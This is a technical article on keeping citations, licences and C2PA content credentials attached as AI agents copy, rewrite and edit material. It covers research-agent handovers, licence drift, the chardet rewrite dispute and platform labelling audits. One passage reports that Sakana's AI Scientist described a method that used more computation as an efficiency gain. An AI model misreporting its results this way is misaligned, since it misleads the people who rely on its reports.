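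Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking, and adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. Those points are fair, and newer models have come out since. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so current figures are probably better. But the basic file and code tools in the study lowered scores by an average of six points across four models. The models often used the tools to rewrite whole files instead of making small changes.

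It's safer to protect citations with a program outside the model. An edit can do what the user asked and still delete a citation or overwrite a co-author's revision, as the introduction to *RevGuard* (2026) points out. *RevGuard* treats each edit as a transaction that must satisfy a contract fixed in advance and tied to one version of the document. A developer could write a contract that rejects any edit removing a citation from a paragraph the agent had no reason to change.

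### Keeping the source attached

Replacing notes with snippets helped AI-Q because the orchestrator no longer depended on another agent's summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, isolated the effect of relying on such summaries in 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents each played one round and left the next agent a note of up to 300 characters. With all six models, the chain of agents learned less than a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its history.

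Most of the loss in the two strongest models came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could also read the full record of earlier rounds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 70% of the loss and GPT-6 Astra 82%, on the ten games where each had lost the most. The notes did not get longer. Telling the writer to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference. These games tested whether agents could pass on rules they had worked out, so the percentages don't apply to citations. But keeping the original pages and giving them to whichever agent writes the next summary would probably help with citations too.

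**Stable identifiers.** Each researcher in AI-Q numbers its own sources, so [3] can refer to different pages in two notes. MS-Agent gives each note a unique label, but the label identifies the note instead of the source page, and the orchestrator doesn't always replace it with a web address. The numbered-source method for AI answers avoids both problems if all the agents share one list and a program fills in the addresses at the end.

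An identifier for a passage should include the quoted words, not just a position such as "paragraph 4". If a web page gains a new opening paragraph, "paragraph 4" points to the wrong passage, but a program can still search for the quotation. Althoubi (2026) compared the two methods for code edits in *Look Before You Leap*. When files had shifted by a single line, edits located by line number corrupted 99.1% of them without raising an error, while edits located by quoting the surrounding text failed visibly.

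The record should also show when the system fetched the page. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) reports that outdated notes from an earlier agent harmed every model that had nothing current to compare them with. It recommends that a person or a system curate the notes before the next agent receives them.

**Links from claims to evidence.** *Argus* (2026) describes a research system whose agents share a graph of linked records. The graph stores each piece of evidence with its web address and labels each link between evidence and a claim as supporting or contradicting. The system counts a page only once, however many searching agents find it, so repetition isn't mistaken for corroboration. If a claim remains unverified, the system searches for an independent source.

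For data analysis, *VeriGraph* (2026) uses separate links for calculating a result from data, stating that result in words, and deriving a further claim from it. This makes it possible to tell a wrong calculation from a wrong description of a correct one. *EviGraph* (2026) lets several findings jointly support or qualify one claim, which a list of steps can't easily represent.

For the kelp report, a claim record might look like this:

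| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Kelp cover in Sorrel Bay rose 38% between 2019 and 2025 |
| Evidence | "rose 38% between 2019 and 2025" |
| Source | S17: Mara Lindqvist, *The Saltmarsh Quarterly* |
| Relation | Supports |
| Earlier source | S18: Adeyemi and Roth, linked from S17, not yet opened |

The last row prevents a common mistake. Without it, an orchestrator might cite the study directly, although no agent has read it.

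**Labels that follow the data.** An agent can also lose a source when it calls a tool, saves something to memory or delegates a task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a security monitor that checks labels on data at all of these points. A label limits what an agent may do with a document and where the agent may send it. An agent can pass on only the permissions it has.

Source labels could be passed along the same way, but they need a different rule for combining. When an agent writes a note from three pages, the note should inherit all three labels, and only a deliberate check should remove one. This rule tends to credit too many sources. A summary of 40 pages would carry 40 labels, most of them irrelevant to any given sentence. Labels therefore work best for narrowing down which sources a sentence could have come from, and a claim record can then identify the right one.

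### Action logs and evidence

W3C's provenance model can describe an agent pipeline with little adaptation. When an AI model summarises a web page in a note, the page and the note are entities, the summarising step is an activity, and the AI model is an agent responsible for it. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends W3C's model for AI agents. According to *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), the extension records prompts, responses and decisions and links them to the rest of the workflow. The review also recommends recording the AI model's version, its exact input and settings, and the rule that turned its output into an action.

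Such a record helps a developer find where a citation disappeared. Hirsch and colleagues had to write separate software to read the logs of each of their three systems because the logs had no shared format.

A log of actions may show that a researcher opened Lindqvist's article at 10:02 and sent the orchestrator a note at 10:05, but it doesn't show whether the article supports the sentence in the report. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents need claim-level auditability, meaning that a reader can trace each important claim to the specific evidence for it.

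One of their cases concerns The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers. The goal was to train a neural network with less computation and no loss of accuracy. The new method raised accuracy but used more computation, and the system's paper still presented it as an improvement in efficiency. A complete log would have recorded every step correctly, including the extra computation, but nothing in it would have linked the word "efficiency" to the measurement that contradicted it.

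Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring, roughly, how many claims have recorded evidence, whether that evidence holds up, whether conflicts between sources are visible, and how much work an audit takes. The amount of audit work is easy to overlook. A report with 300 claims, each linked to a 90-page PDF, is traceable in principle, but few readers would check it.

The opposite mistake is to keep evidence links but no log. ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude* describes a system where a separate CitationAgent reads the finished report and the documents and decides where citations belong. It works from the documents, so it can restore links that other agents dropped. But like other citations added afterwards, these links don't show where a statement came from. To find that out, a developer also needs the log, and even the log only shows what the model received.

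### Cost in context and speed

Raw source material takes up far more of a model's context (the text it can consider at once) than notes do. If a system retrieves 60 pages, their full text might exceed 100,000 words. A 300-word snippet from each page would bring the total to 18,000 words, while ten 400-word notes would come to 4,000.

Long inputs are more expensive and can also make the output worse. In the editing experiments by Laban and colleagues, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9% for documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant documents from the input raised four models' scores by 2 to 8 points. Snippets are a reasonable compromise, since report quality hardly changed when AI-Q's orchestrator received them. The complete pages can stay in storage for an agent or a checker to open when needed.

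Identifiers add less text, only a few characters per sentence. Rigid message formats add a little more and don't always help. In Zeng's test, the strong model needed 194 tokens per message in JSON, a structured data format, and 143 in ordinary prose with an instruction to keep all names, numbers and codes exact. It kept nearly all the facts in both formats. The small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first converted the brief to JSON, then only about five more percentage points over the next five handovers. JSON is therefore more useful when a program, rather than a small model, fills it in at the start.

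Checking also adds cost and delay. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that adding reviewers that can reject a coding agent's work and send it back raised the total cost to about 1.5 to 1.8 times the original. A research system that checked every note this way might see a similar increase, and its orchestrator would have to wait for each rejected note to come back.

Much of the checking doesn't need a model, however. A program can confirm almost instantly that an identifier is on the list, that a quotation appears on the stored page, and that an edit hasn't removed a citation. The slower check of whether a source supports a sentence can wait for the sentences that reach the final report, which avoids spending money on notes that nobody uses. If a builder can make only one change to the agents themselves, the added instruction is the obvious choice, because it's one sentence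 long and in AI-Q it raised citation recall as much as the raw snippets did.

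## Keeping licences with datasets and code

Coding agents copy and rewrite software much as research agents copy and rewrite web pages. But code and datasets come with conditions on reuse, which are usually in a separate file.

Suppose Adeyemi and Roth publish the code behind their kelp study as a package called kelptools (also invented). The top folder of its repository has a file named LICENSE, which contains the text of the MIT licence and the line "Copyright 2025 Adeyemi and Roth". An agent at another company finds a useful 25-line function in the package and pastes it into its own program. The function itself includes neither the authors' names nor the licence, so copying it once is enough to lose both.

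### What the licences require

The MIT licence is permissive, which means people may use, change and sell the software with few conditions. The main condition is that the copyright notice and the licence text "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, also requires people to state the changes they make.

Copyleft licences also require derived works to keep the same licence, as CC BY-SA does for articles. The GNU General Public License (GPL) applies this requirement to anyone who distributes a program derived from the original. The Affero version (AGPL) extends it to software that people use over a network. The Lesser version (LGPL), common for libraries, can allow a program under another licence to use the library, but changes to the library itself stay under the LGPL.

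No fixed number of lines counts as a "substantial portion", so a builder can't be sure that a short function is exempt. It's safer to keep the notice for anything longer than a few obvious lines.

A licence line in every file helps. Asahi Linux's *Copyright policy*, from a project that brings Linux to Apple's computers, gives this example, which uses the standard SPDX identifiers:

`// SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-2.0+ OR MIT`

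An agent that copies the whole file will also copy this line, but one that copies a single function may not. Under the policy, developers should also not list authors in source files, because such lists are hard to maintain, so the line preserves the licence but not the credit.

A file can have a different licence from its repository. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found copyleft code in a training dataset built only from permissively licensed repositories.

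### Licence labels on datasets and models

Most developers get datasets and ready-made models from Hugging Face, a site where publishers pick a licence label for each item. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an early large audit of such labels, traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections widely used to fine-tune language models. According to a summary in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), many of the datasets had no explicit licence documentation, and some permissive labels conflicted with the underlying sources. Hosting sites also listed some datasets under looser terms than their creators intended.

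In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) linked datasets to the models trained on them, and models to applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They checked whether each model and application had the same type of licence as what it was built on. They call the loss of licence obligations along this chain "licence drift".

| Type of licence on the model | Main condition | Applications with the same type |
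|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Keep the notices | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | Same terms for derived works | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | No commercial use | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (weaker copyleft) | Same terms for changed versions | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licence | Limits on use, such as no military applications | 0.4% |

The researchers found incompatible licences in 17.5% of the links from datasets to models and 35.5% of the links from models to applications.

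The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how machine-learning licences are treated. Permissively licensed applications that used a model with a machine-learning licence made up 84.9% of the conflicts at that step. Without them, conflicts would fall to about 5% of links. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover machine-learning licences, only 3.2% of links conflicted.

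Many of the disputed cases may be harmless. The researchers note that machine-learning licences commonly let an application's own code have a different licence, provided that the model's terms come with it. They also identified a model's use from Python code that loads it, and such code often downloads the model when the program runs, so the repository may not contain a copy. The conflict over non-commercial models is more serious, because changing the application's licence cannot make commercial use lawful.

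*Permissive-Washing*, the group's 2026 follow-up, looked for the actual licence texts and notices in 28,724 chains where the dataset, the model and the application each had a permissive licence label (MIT, Apache or BSD).

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has both the licence text and a copyright notice | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Someone who downloads one without the text and wants to comply with the MIT licence has no notice to preserve. Only 27.6% of models kept the notice from a dataset that had one, and only 5.75% of applications kept the notice from such a model.

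Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without the notices may fall outside the licence. That warning is reasonable for anyone who ships a copy of a model with an application. The argument is weaker for an application that only downloads the model, and for a model trained on a dataset, since the law on whether training needs permission is unsettled. Even so, a retention rate of 5.75% is very low, and it covers only the licences whose conditions are easiest to meet.

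### Licensed code in a model's output

A model can also reproduce licensed code it learned in training, even when it has no repository or file to copy from. *LiCoEval* tests how often this happens and whether the model can name the licence.

Xu and colleagues first needed a standard for telling copying from coincidence. They had one model complete 10,000 Python functions from its training data and 10,000 it had probably never seen. From the results, they chose four criteria for "striking similarity":

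- the original function has more than ten lines;
- it has a cyclomatic complexity above 3, a measure of how many paths the code can take;
- the text similarity between the two versions is above 0.6 out of 1;
- at least one comment is identical.

Twenty-four of the completed functions met all four criteria, and all 24 came from the training data. In a second test with two models, 33 functions met the criteria, again all from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers judged these pairs without knowing their origin. On average, they ruled out independent creation for 32 of the 33.

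The benchmark itself has 4,187 functions from widely copied Python files with a licence in the header. The model receives the material that precedes a function's body, such as its name and description, and writes the rest. If the result is strikingly similar to the original, the researchers ask the model for the licence. They tested 14 models, including these five:

| Model | Strikingly similar functions | Right licence, permissive code | Right licence, copyleft code |
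|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |

Across all 14 models, only 25 of the strikingly similar functions were copyleft, and the models gave the right licence for two of them. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out admissions of copyleft copying. A simpler explanation is that the models default to a common licence. Apache 2.0 covers about 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would score around 84% on permissive code and zero on copyleft. GPT-4o's scores show much the same pattern. A correct answer in this test is therefore weak evidence that the model has retained where the code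 came from.

The 1% to 2% isn't a rate for everyday programming either. The benchmark uses popular functions and supplies their original descriptions, which makes copying more likely, but the strict criteria miss copies without a matching comment.

*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) used a looser standard for ChatGPT. It compared generated methods (functions within a larger unit called a class) with existing copyleft code and found a similarity above 0.7 in up to 3.35% of them. Giving ChatGPT the surrounding class instead of just a descriptive comment tended to increase the similarity. This matters more now than it did for chatbots because coding agents routinely read the surrounding code.

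Nobody seems to have published a rerun of *LiCoEval* on the leading models of late 2026, so its 2024 rates may be too high or too low for them. Builders should test the model they use.

### Matching output against public code

A code-referencing filter compares a model's output with an index of public code. It can block a match or show the developer the matching repository and its licence. GitHub Copilot has a setting to block these matches. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that searches the web for the likely origin and licence of generated code.

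These filters can miss copies. Xu and colleagues cite a complaint from October 2022 by the developer Tim Davis, who said that Copilot produced large chunks of his LGPL code with no credit or licence while the block was on. (Copilot's reproduction of licensed code is also at issue in the lawsuit *Doe v. GitHub*.)

A filter that searches for exact text finds verbatim copies but can fail when the model renames the variables. Detectors such as JPlag and MOSS were built to catch students' plagiarism, so they ignore names, comments and layout. They can find a renamed or lightly edited copy, but they aren't designed to find code that does the same job with a different structure. No filter can match code that isn't in its index, which may leave out private repositories and other hosting sites.

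A correct match can still lead to the wrong licence. For half of *LiCoEval*'s functions, the source file appeared in at least 54 projects, and one file was in 42,476. Some of those projects may have removed the original licence notice. A filter that reports the first match could credit a project that copied the code and show that project's licence, just as a search engine may credit Yahoo News for a newspaper's article. Developers should look for the oldest copy with a notice in the file.

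### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a widely used Python library that detects which character encoding a text uses. In March 2026, its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, replaced the whole library with an AI-assisted rewrite and changed its licence. Mark Pilgrim had released chardet under the LGPL in 2006, and Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would relicense it if he could.

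Blanchard produced version 7.0.0, a "ground-up" rewrite, with Anthropic's Claude and released it under the MIT licence. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He argued that the LGPL requires modified versions to stay under the LGPL, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference because the people behind it had "ample exposure" to the original. In his view, using a code generator gave them no extra rights.

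Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, quotes Blanchard's reply. Blanchard admitted that he knew the old code well and that this wasn't a traditional clean-room rewrite. But he argued that the purpose of a clean room is to produce code that isn't derived from the original, and that he could show this by measurement. JPlag found a similarity of at most 1.29% between the new version and the previous one, while other releases had scored 80% to 93%. He also said that he had started in an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and reviewed all the results.

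Some details complicate his account. The published plan for the rewrite shows that Claude consulted one file from the old code, a list of character sets and their properties. Claude's training data also very likely included chardet. The new version kept the old name, so people who updated the package got different code under a different licence. Corbet adds that a translation of chardet into another programming language would score low on similarity, yet most people would still call it derived.

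Willison leaned towards accepting the rewrite as legitimate. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, because as far as he knew nobody had identified any protected expression from the old versions in the new one. I find his argument more persuasive than the similarity score because it is about what was copied. But it's one lawyer's informal view, and no court has ruled on the case.

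Three weeks after the rewrite, Blanchard changed the licence again, to 0BSD, which doesn't require attribution. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) now describes 7.0.0 as a "0BSD-licensed rewrite", although it was first released under MIT. In July, Leon Anavi proposed an update for Yocto, a project for building custom Linux systems. His patch, *python3-chardet* (Anavi, 2026), described the licence change as MIT to 0BSD, but another developer pointed out that Yocto's existing version was under the LGPL. Anavi had taken "MIT" from chardet's latest licence commit, which didn't mention the original licence.

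Yocto rejected the update. According to an earlier Yocto commit quoted in the discussion, the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora were also avoiding version 7.

### What a clean-room rewrite requires

In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original program and writes a specification. A second team, which never reads the original code, writes a new program from the specification. Compaq copied the basic software of IBM's personal computer this way in the 1980s. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a US court held that a rewrite made by this method didn't infringe. Before comparing the two programs, the court set aside elements that were needed for efficiency or required by outside constraints.

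A coding agent can do the work of both teams in one session, so the separation disappears unless someone enforces it. A builder could have one agent write the specification, then give only that document to a second agent in an empty workspace. The second agent's training data may still include the original.

Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested whether a score like Blanchard's can show that the separation existed. They gave three coding agents full access to six copyleft Python projects and asked for ground-up rewrites. Each agent rewrote each project three times, for 54 rewrites in total.

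The median JPlag similarity to the original was 12.6%, and six rewrites scored below 5%. Twenty-two rewrites scored no higher than 10.5%, the highest score between rewrites of different projects. The agents had access to the original throughout, so a score of 1.29% could come from either independent work or a rewrite of the old code, though a high score is still good evidence of copying.

The similarity score also varied widely between identical runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's three rewrites of one project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of project and agent, the lowest score in three runs was 17.2% or less. Someone who wanted a low score could run the agent a few times and publish only the lowest-scoring result.

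The researchers then looked for other traces of the original, such as the outside libraries a program uses. The rewrites shared 54% of the original's libraries, as did programs written independently for the same task, compared with only 10% for unrelated projects. Shared libraries therefore didn't distinguish rewrites from independent work, since any face-swapping program, for example, needs similar image libraries. There was only one independent program for each project, all by the same author, so a better trace may still turn up.

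Moumoula and colleagues conclude that evidence about the process is more useful than evidence about the output. Only the prompts, logs and workspace contents showed that the agents had the original. The chardet case supports this, because the published plan revealed Claude's use of the old file and the similarity score did not.

The concern now affects permissively licensed projects too. In November 2026, Asahi Linux announced that it was moving its code from the MIT licence to the GPL, as Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports. According to the Russian report *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), makers of commercial clones had published derived versions without credit or used AI tools to rewrite code and hide where it came from. The report says the MIT licence allows these practices, although leaving the licence notice out of a copy already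 breaks its terms. The GPL will give Asahi a stronger claim against closed versions, but it won't make disguised rewrites easier to detect.

### Recording AI help in commits

Developers save changes to a repository as commits, each with a message. At the end of the message, they can add trailers, which are lines in a fixed format, to record who wrote, reviewed or tested the change. Linux kernel contributors have for years used a Signed-off-by trailer to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code.

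Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a policy that came out with Linux 7.0 in 2026, AI agents may not add this trailer, because only a person can legally make the certification. The person who submits the code must review it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it. AI help goes in a separate trailer:

`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

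The policy followed a discussion at the 2025 Maintainers Summit. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to write the rules down but didn't commit to enforcing them. A missing trailer therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the code unaided.

In July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". In his patch, *coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026), he argues that naming the model gives companies free advertising and adds little useful information. The name probably does add little when judging a single patch. But if researchers later find that a particular model often reproduces licensed code, a project won't be able to find the affected commits unless it recorded the model version.

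Chardet records AI help in its changelog instead. Changes marked "via Claude" were developed with Claude Code, and a note at the top says that Blanchard directed the design, reviewed all the output and takes responsibility for it. An earlier version of the changelog credited the rewrite to Blanchard alone. Users can find a changelog more easily than a commit message, and people who download only the files don't get the commit trailers. But a maintainer can revise a changelog later, while trailers are harder to change unnoticed.

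Neither type of record identifies the source of the code. A trailer can show that a model helped with a function, but not that the function came from kelptools.

### Recording, scanning and restoring

A pipeline that handles code or data can keep its licences with three steps.

**1. Record the licence at intake.** Before an agent uses a dataset, a model or someone else's code, a program should save the licence text and notices along with the exact version. For the kelptools function, the record might look like this:

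| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | `smooth_cover`, 25 lines |
| Source | kelptools repository, with the file path and commit number |
| Licence | MIT, full text saved from the LICENSE file |
| Copyright notice | "Copyright 2025 Adeyemi and Roth" |
| Licence line in the file | None |
| Changes | None yet |

The program should read the files as well as the label. If a label comes without the licence text, someone should ask the publisher to add it. A model's record should also cover its base model and any listed training datasets. To find models that developers have already built in, a program can search the code for the commands that load them. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) used 363 patterns for such commands, from 23 Python libraries.

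A licence scanner such as ScanCode can find licence texts and copyright notices in an agent's output, but it can't find borrowed code that arrived without them. *Detecting Method Level License Conflicts in the Worldwide Software Ecosystem* (Islam, Kaipa and Jansen, 2024) cites earlier studies in which tools that rely on declared licences worked only about half the time. The pipeline therefore also needs a similarity check. It makes sense to compare the output first with everything in the agent's workspace, because that set is small and its licences are on record, and then with public code. A person should review any match. A low similarity score doesn't rule out copying, so the pipeline should keep the prompts, logs and a list of the files the agent could read.

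**3. Restoring the notices before release.** For the kelptools function, the developer adds Adeyemi and Roth's notice and the MIT text to a file of third-party notices, and puts a comment pointing to that file above the function. For Apache-licensed code, the developer also has to state any changes. If the match is copyleft code, a notice isn't enough. The developer has to release the program under compatible terms, get permission from the copyright holders, or remove the code and have someone who hasn't read it write a replacement. A dataset licensed only for non-commercial use usually has to come out of a commercial product.

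The last check should run on the package users will download, not on the repository, because build tools can leave out licence files. A program can check that the package includes the matching notice for every recorded item it still contains, and stop the release if any notice is missing.

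## Attaching signed content credentials and getting them through editing and upload

Anyone can rewrite a licence file or a photo credit without leaving a trace. Content Credentials, the signed provenance records that follow the C2PA standard, let a program detect changes to the file or the record, because each record matches one exact version of the file. The exact match also makes the credentials fragile, because routine steps such as resizing an image for a website can invalidate or delete them.

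### Building and checking a manifest

A manifest is the signed bundle of statements that makes up one Content Credential. When Ines Duarte photographs the kelp in Sorrel Bay, her camera builds one from the parts described in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026):

1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the photograph, such as the time and the camera model.
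2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short code that changes if even one byte does, and stores it as another assertion. C2PA calls this one the hard binding, because it ties the manifest to the file.
3. It writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key.
5. It stores the assertions, claim and signature inside the image file. If the format has no room for them, they can go in a separate "sidecar" file.

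As Young and colleagues describe, a validator then finds the manifest, checks the signature, recomputes the image's hash and compares it with the stored one. An altered assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and an altered claim no longer matches the signature.

Anyone can make a key and sign a file with it, so each signer also needs a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who holds the key. Validators check certificates against a trust list that C2PA maintains. A secure timestamp records when the file was signed, so a validator can accept a certificate that was valid then but has since expired.

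### Editing, resizing and uploading the photograph

The camera's hash covers only the data the camera recorded, so every edit needs a new manifest. The editing program writes one for the new version, lists the old version as an ingredient, and keeps the old manifest in the file.

Suppose Duarte crops the photograph and sends it to *The Saltmarsh Quarterly*. A picture editor there uses a generative AI tool to remove a buoy, and the magazine's web server makes a smaller copy for phones. If every program supports the standard, the last file contains four manifests:

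| Version | What its manifest records | Ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. From the camera | Created by a camera | None |
| 2. Cropped | Opened, then cropped | Version 1 |
| 3. Buoy removed | Opened, then edited with generative AI | Version 2 |
| 4. Resized | Opened, then resized | Version 3 |

The validator can compare only the newest hash with the file, because the earlier versions are gone. For those versions, it has to rely on each program having checked the file it opened.

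For the AI edit, the manifest also needs a digital source type, a standard term for how the content was made. C2PA has one term for pictures made entirely by a model and another for existing pictures that a model has altered. The tool should also record where it made the change, if it can. Viewing software could then draw a box around the spot where the buoy was, so readers could see that the kelp is untouched.

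Some AI services return images without a manifest. A pipeline that calls such a service can still list the image as an ingredient and declare that it came from AI.

The fourth manifest exists only if the web server can sign files, and many can't. If the server strips metadata, readers get a photograph with no record. If it copies the old manifests into the smaller file, the hash doesn't match and the validator reports that the image has changed since signing. The mismatch may be worse for the magazine, because it makes a routine resize look like tampering.

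When someone posts the photograph on a social site, the site may delete the manifests or leave them in the file. Either way, it may also read them and show a label.

### What a valid signature proves

If every check passes, neither the file nor its record has changed since the last signing, and the signer had a trusted certificate. The record can still be false or incomplete. For example, a publisher can sign an old photograph today, and the checks don't verify what it says about the photograph's earlier history.

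Young and colleagues consider a signature made in a secure data centre much more reliable than one made on a personal computer, whose owner can alter the software that writes the manifest. They think phones are easier to secure, but Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image with a valid signature from a phone camera app that held C2PA's highest security rating. A camera signature is therefore good evidence of what has happened to a file since signing, but weaker evidence that the camera photographed the scene.

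### AI disclosure and text in version 2.4

The current specification, version 2.4, includes an assertion for details about the AI model. It must state the type of model, and can also give the name, an identifier, the scientific field and the level of human oversight. Code published by Google (2026) lists three values for oversight: "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated". The signer supplies these descriptions, and the signature doesn't show that a person checked the result.

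C2PA's support for text is newer than its support for images. Version 2.3, released in February 2026, added plain text documents. For source code, web markup and similar files, docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_structured_text* describes a block between fixed "begin" and "end" lines, which a developer can put in a comment. An agent that copied only one function would probably leave the block behind, as it would a licence line. In a PDF, a manifest can mark particular paragraphs as written by AI.

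A summary still can't carry the original article's signature, but the C2PA standard can record the article as a source. An ingredient can have the relationship "inputTo", which marks it as input to a process, such as an AI model, that helped create the new content. C2PA's examples are prompts, reference images and training data, but the definition also seems to fit an article that a model summarises or translates. A signed summary could therefore list Mara Lindqvist's article as an input and refer to the article's own manifest, if it has one. The program that calls the model would have to add this information.

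### Who may sign, and where the creator's name goes

Signing has been less open since 2025, when C2PA began a conformance programme that tests cameras, editing programs, validators and certificate authorities against the specification. Products that pass appear in a public registry, the Conformance Explorer. The programme also withdraws certificates and, since version 2.3, assigns them security levels, so validators can tell well-protected signing services from weakly protected ones. Young and colleagues note that no guidance exists yet on how to show these levels to the public.

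Under this programme the signature belongs to the tool, so if Duarte edits her photograph in Photoshop, the signer is Adobe. IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news industry, explains that the core specification covers how a file was made and what happened to it, but not who was responsible. A valid chain of manifests may therefore omit any mention of Duarte.

The name goes in an addition to the standard from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the file. A companion assertion holds captions, credits, rights and descriptions for blind readers. The publisher signs both with its own certificate, so the published photograph would have two signers:

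| Information | Entry for the kelp photograph | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Last edit | Resized | The tool |
| AI use | Altered with generative AI, with the area marked | The tool |
| Publisher | *The Saltmarsh Quarterly* | The magazine |
| Photographer | Ines Duarte | The magazine |
| Rights | The photograph's own licence | The magazine |

The magazine's signature protects Duarte's name from later changes, but the magazine can still get the name wrong in the first place.

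IPTC keeps a Verified News Publishers List to show that a publisher is genuine, and validators that follow CAWG's rules must support it. Inclusion means that the organisation publishes news, but is not a judgement on quality. A certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, though most of the expense comes from connecting the signing system to the newsroom's software. IPTC knew of only one commercial product with built-in support for the arrangement it recommends.

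### What social platforms label

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has twice tested whether platforms label AI content. In the first audit, from October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 (33%), and Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

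For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved. The result also depended on the device used for the upload.

In an analysis of the second audit, IPTC traced many of the failures to incompatible formats. OpenAI and Google declare AI use inside a C2PA manifest, but in different versions of the standard. Meta puts the same declaration in an ordinary, unsigned metadata field.

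| Platform | OpenAI's manifests | Google's manifests | Meta's unsigned field |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Recognised | Recognised | Not recognised |
| Pinterest | Recognised | Not recognised | Recognised |
| YouTube | Recognised | Not stated | Not recognised |
| TikTok | Not stated | Not stated | Not recognised |
| Instagram | Apparently not read | Apparently not read | Recognised for some images |

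LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the output of two companies out of three, which would give 67% if each company's tools had supplied a third of the test files. If so, each platform could reach 100% by reading one more format, without a better AI detector.

IPTC recommends that AI companies write both the manifest and the unsigned field. That's easy to do and would probably help more than waiting for the platforms to agree. C2PA membership doesn't seem to guarantee good results, since Meta sits on the steering committee and Instagram came last in the audit. According to C2PA, TikTok joined the committee in July 2026, so TikTok's results may have changed since the audit.

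### Stripped, or present but ignored

A missing label doesn't mean that the platform deleted the manifest, because many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator. IPTC reports that LinkedIn does label images with valid credentials, using a "cr" pin that users can click to see the tool and the certificate's owner, but the displayed image no longer contains the manifest. Someone who saves the image from LinkedIn and posts it elsewhere therefore shares a file without the manifest.

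To separate these cases, a tester has to download the posted file and run it through a validator:

| | Platform shows a label | Platform shows no label |
|---|---|---|
| **Manifest still in the file** | Readers and later programs can both use it | Present but ignored |
| **Manifest gone** | Read, shown and then stripped, as on LinkedIn | Stripped, perhaps after internal use |

If a platform ignores a manifest but leaves it in the file, a browser extension or another website can still display it, whereas a stripped manifest can be recovered only from a copy stored elsewhere.

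Indicator's published percentages cover only AI labels. They don't measure how often manifests survive an upload, and a platform could score 100% without ever showing a photographer's name.

### Manifests on the open web

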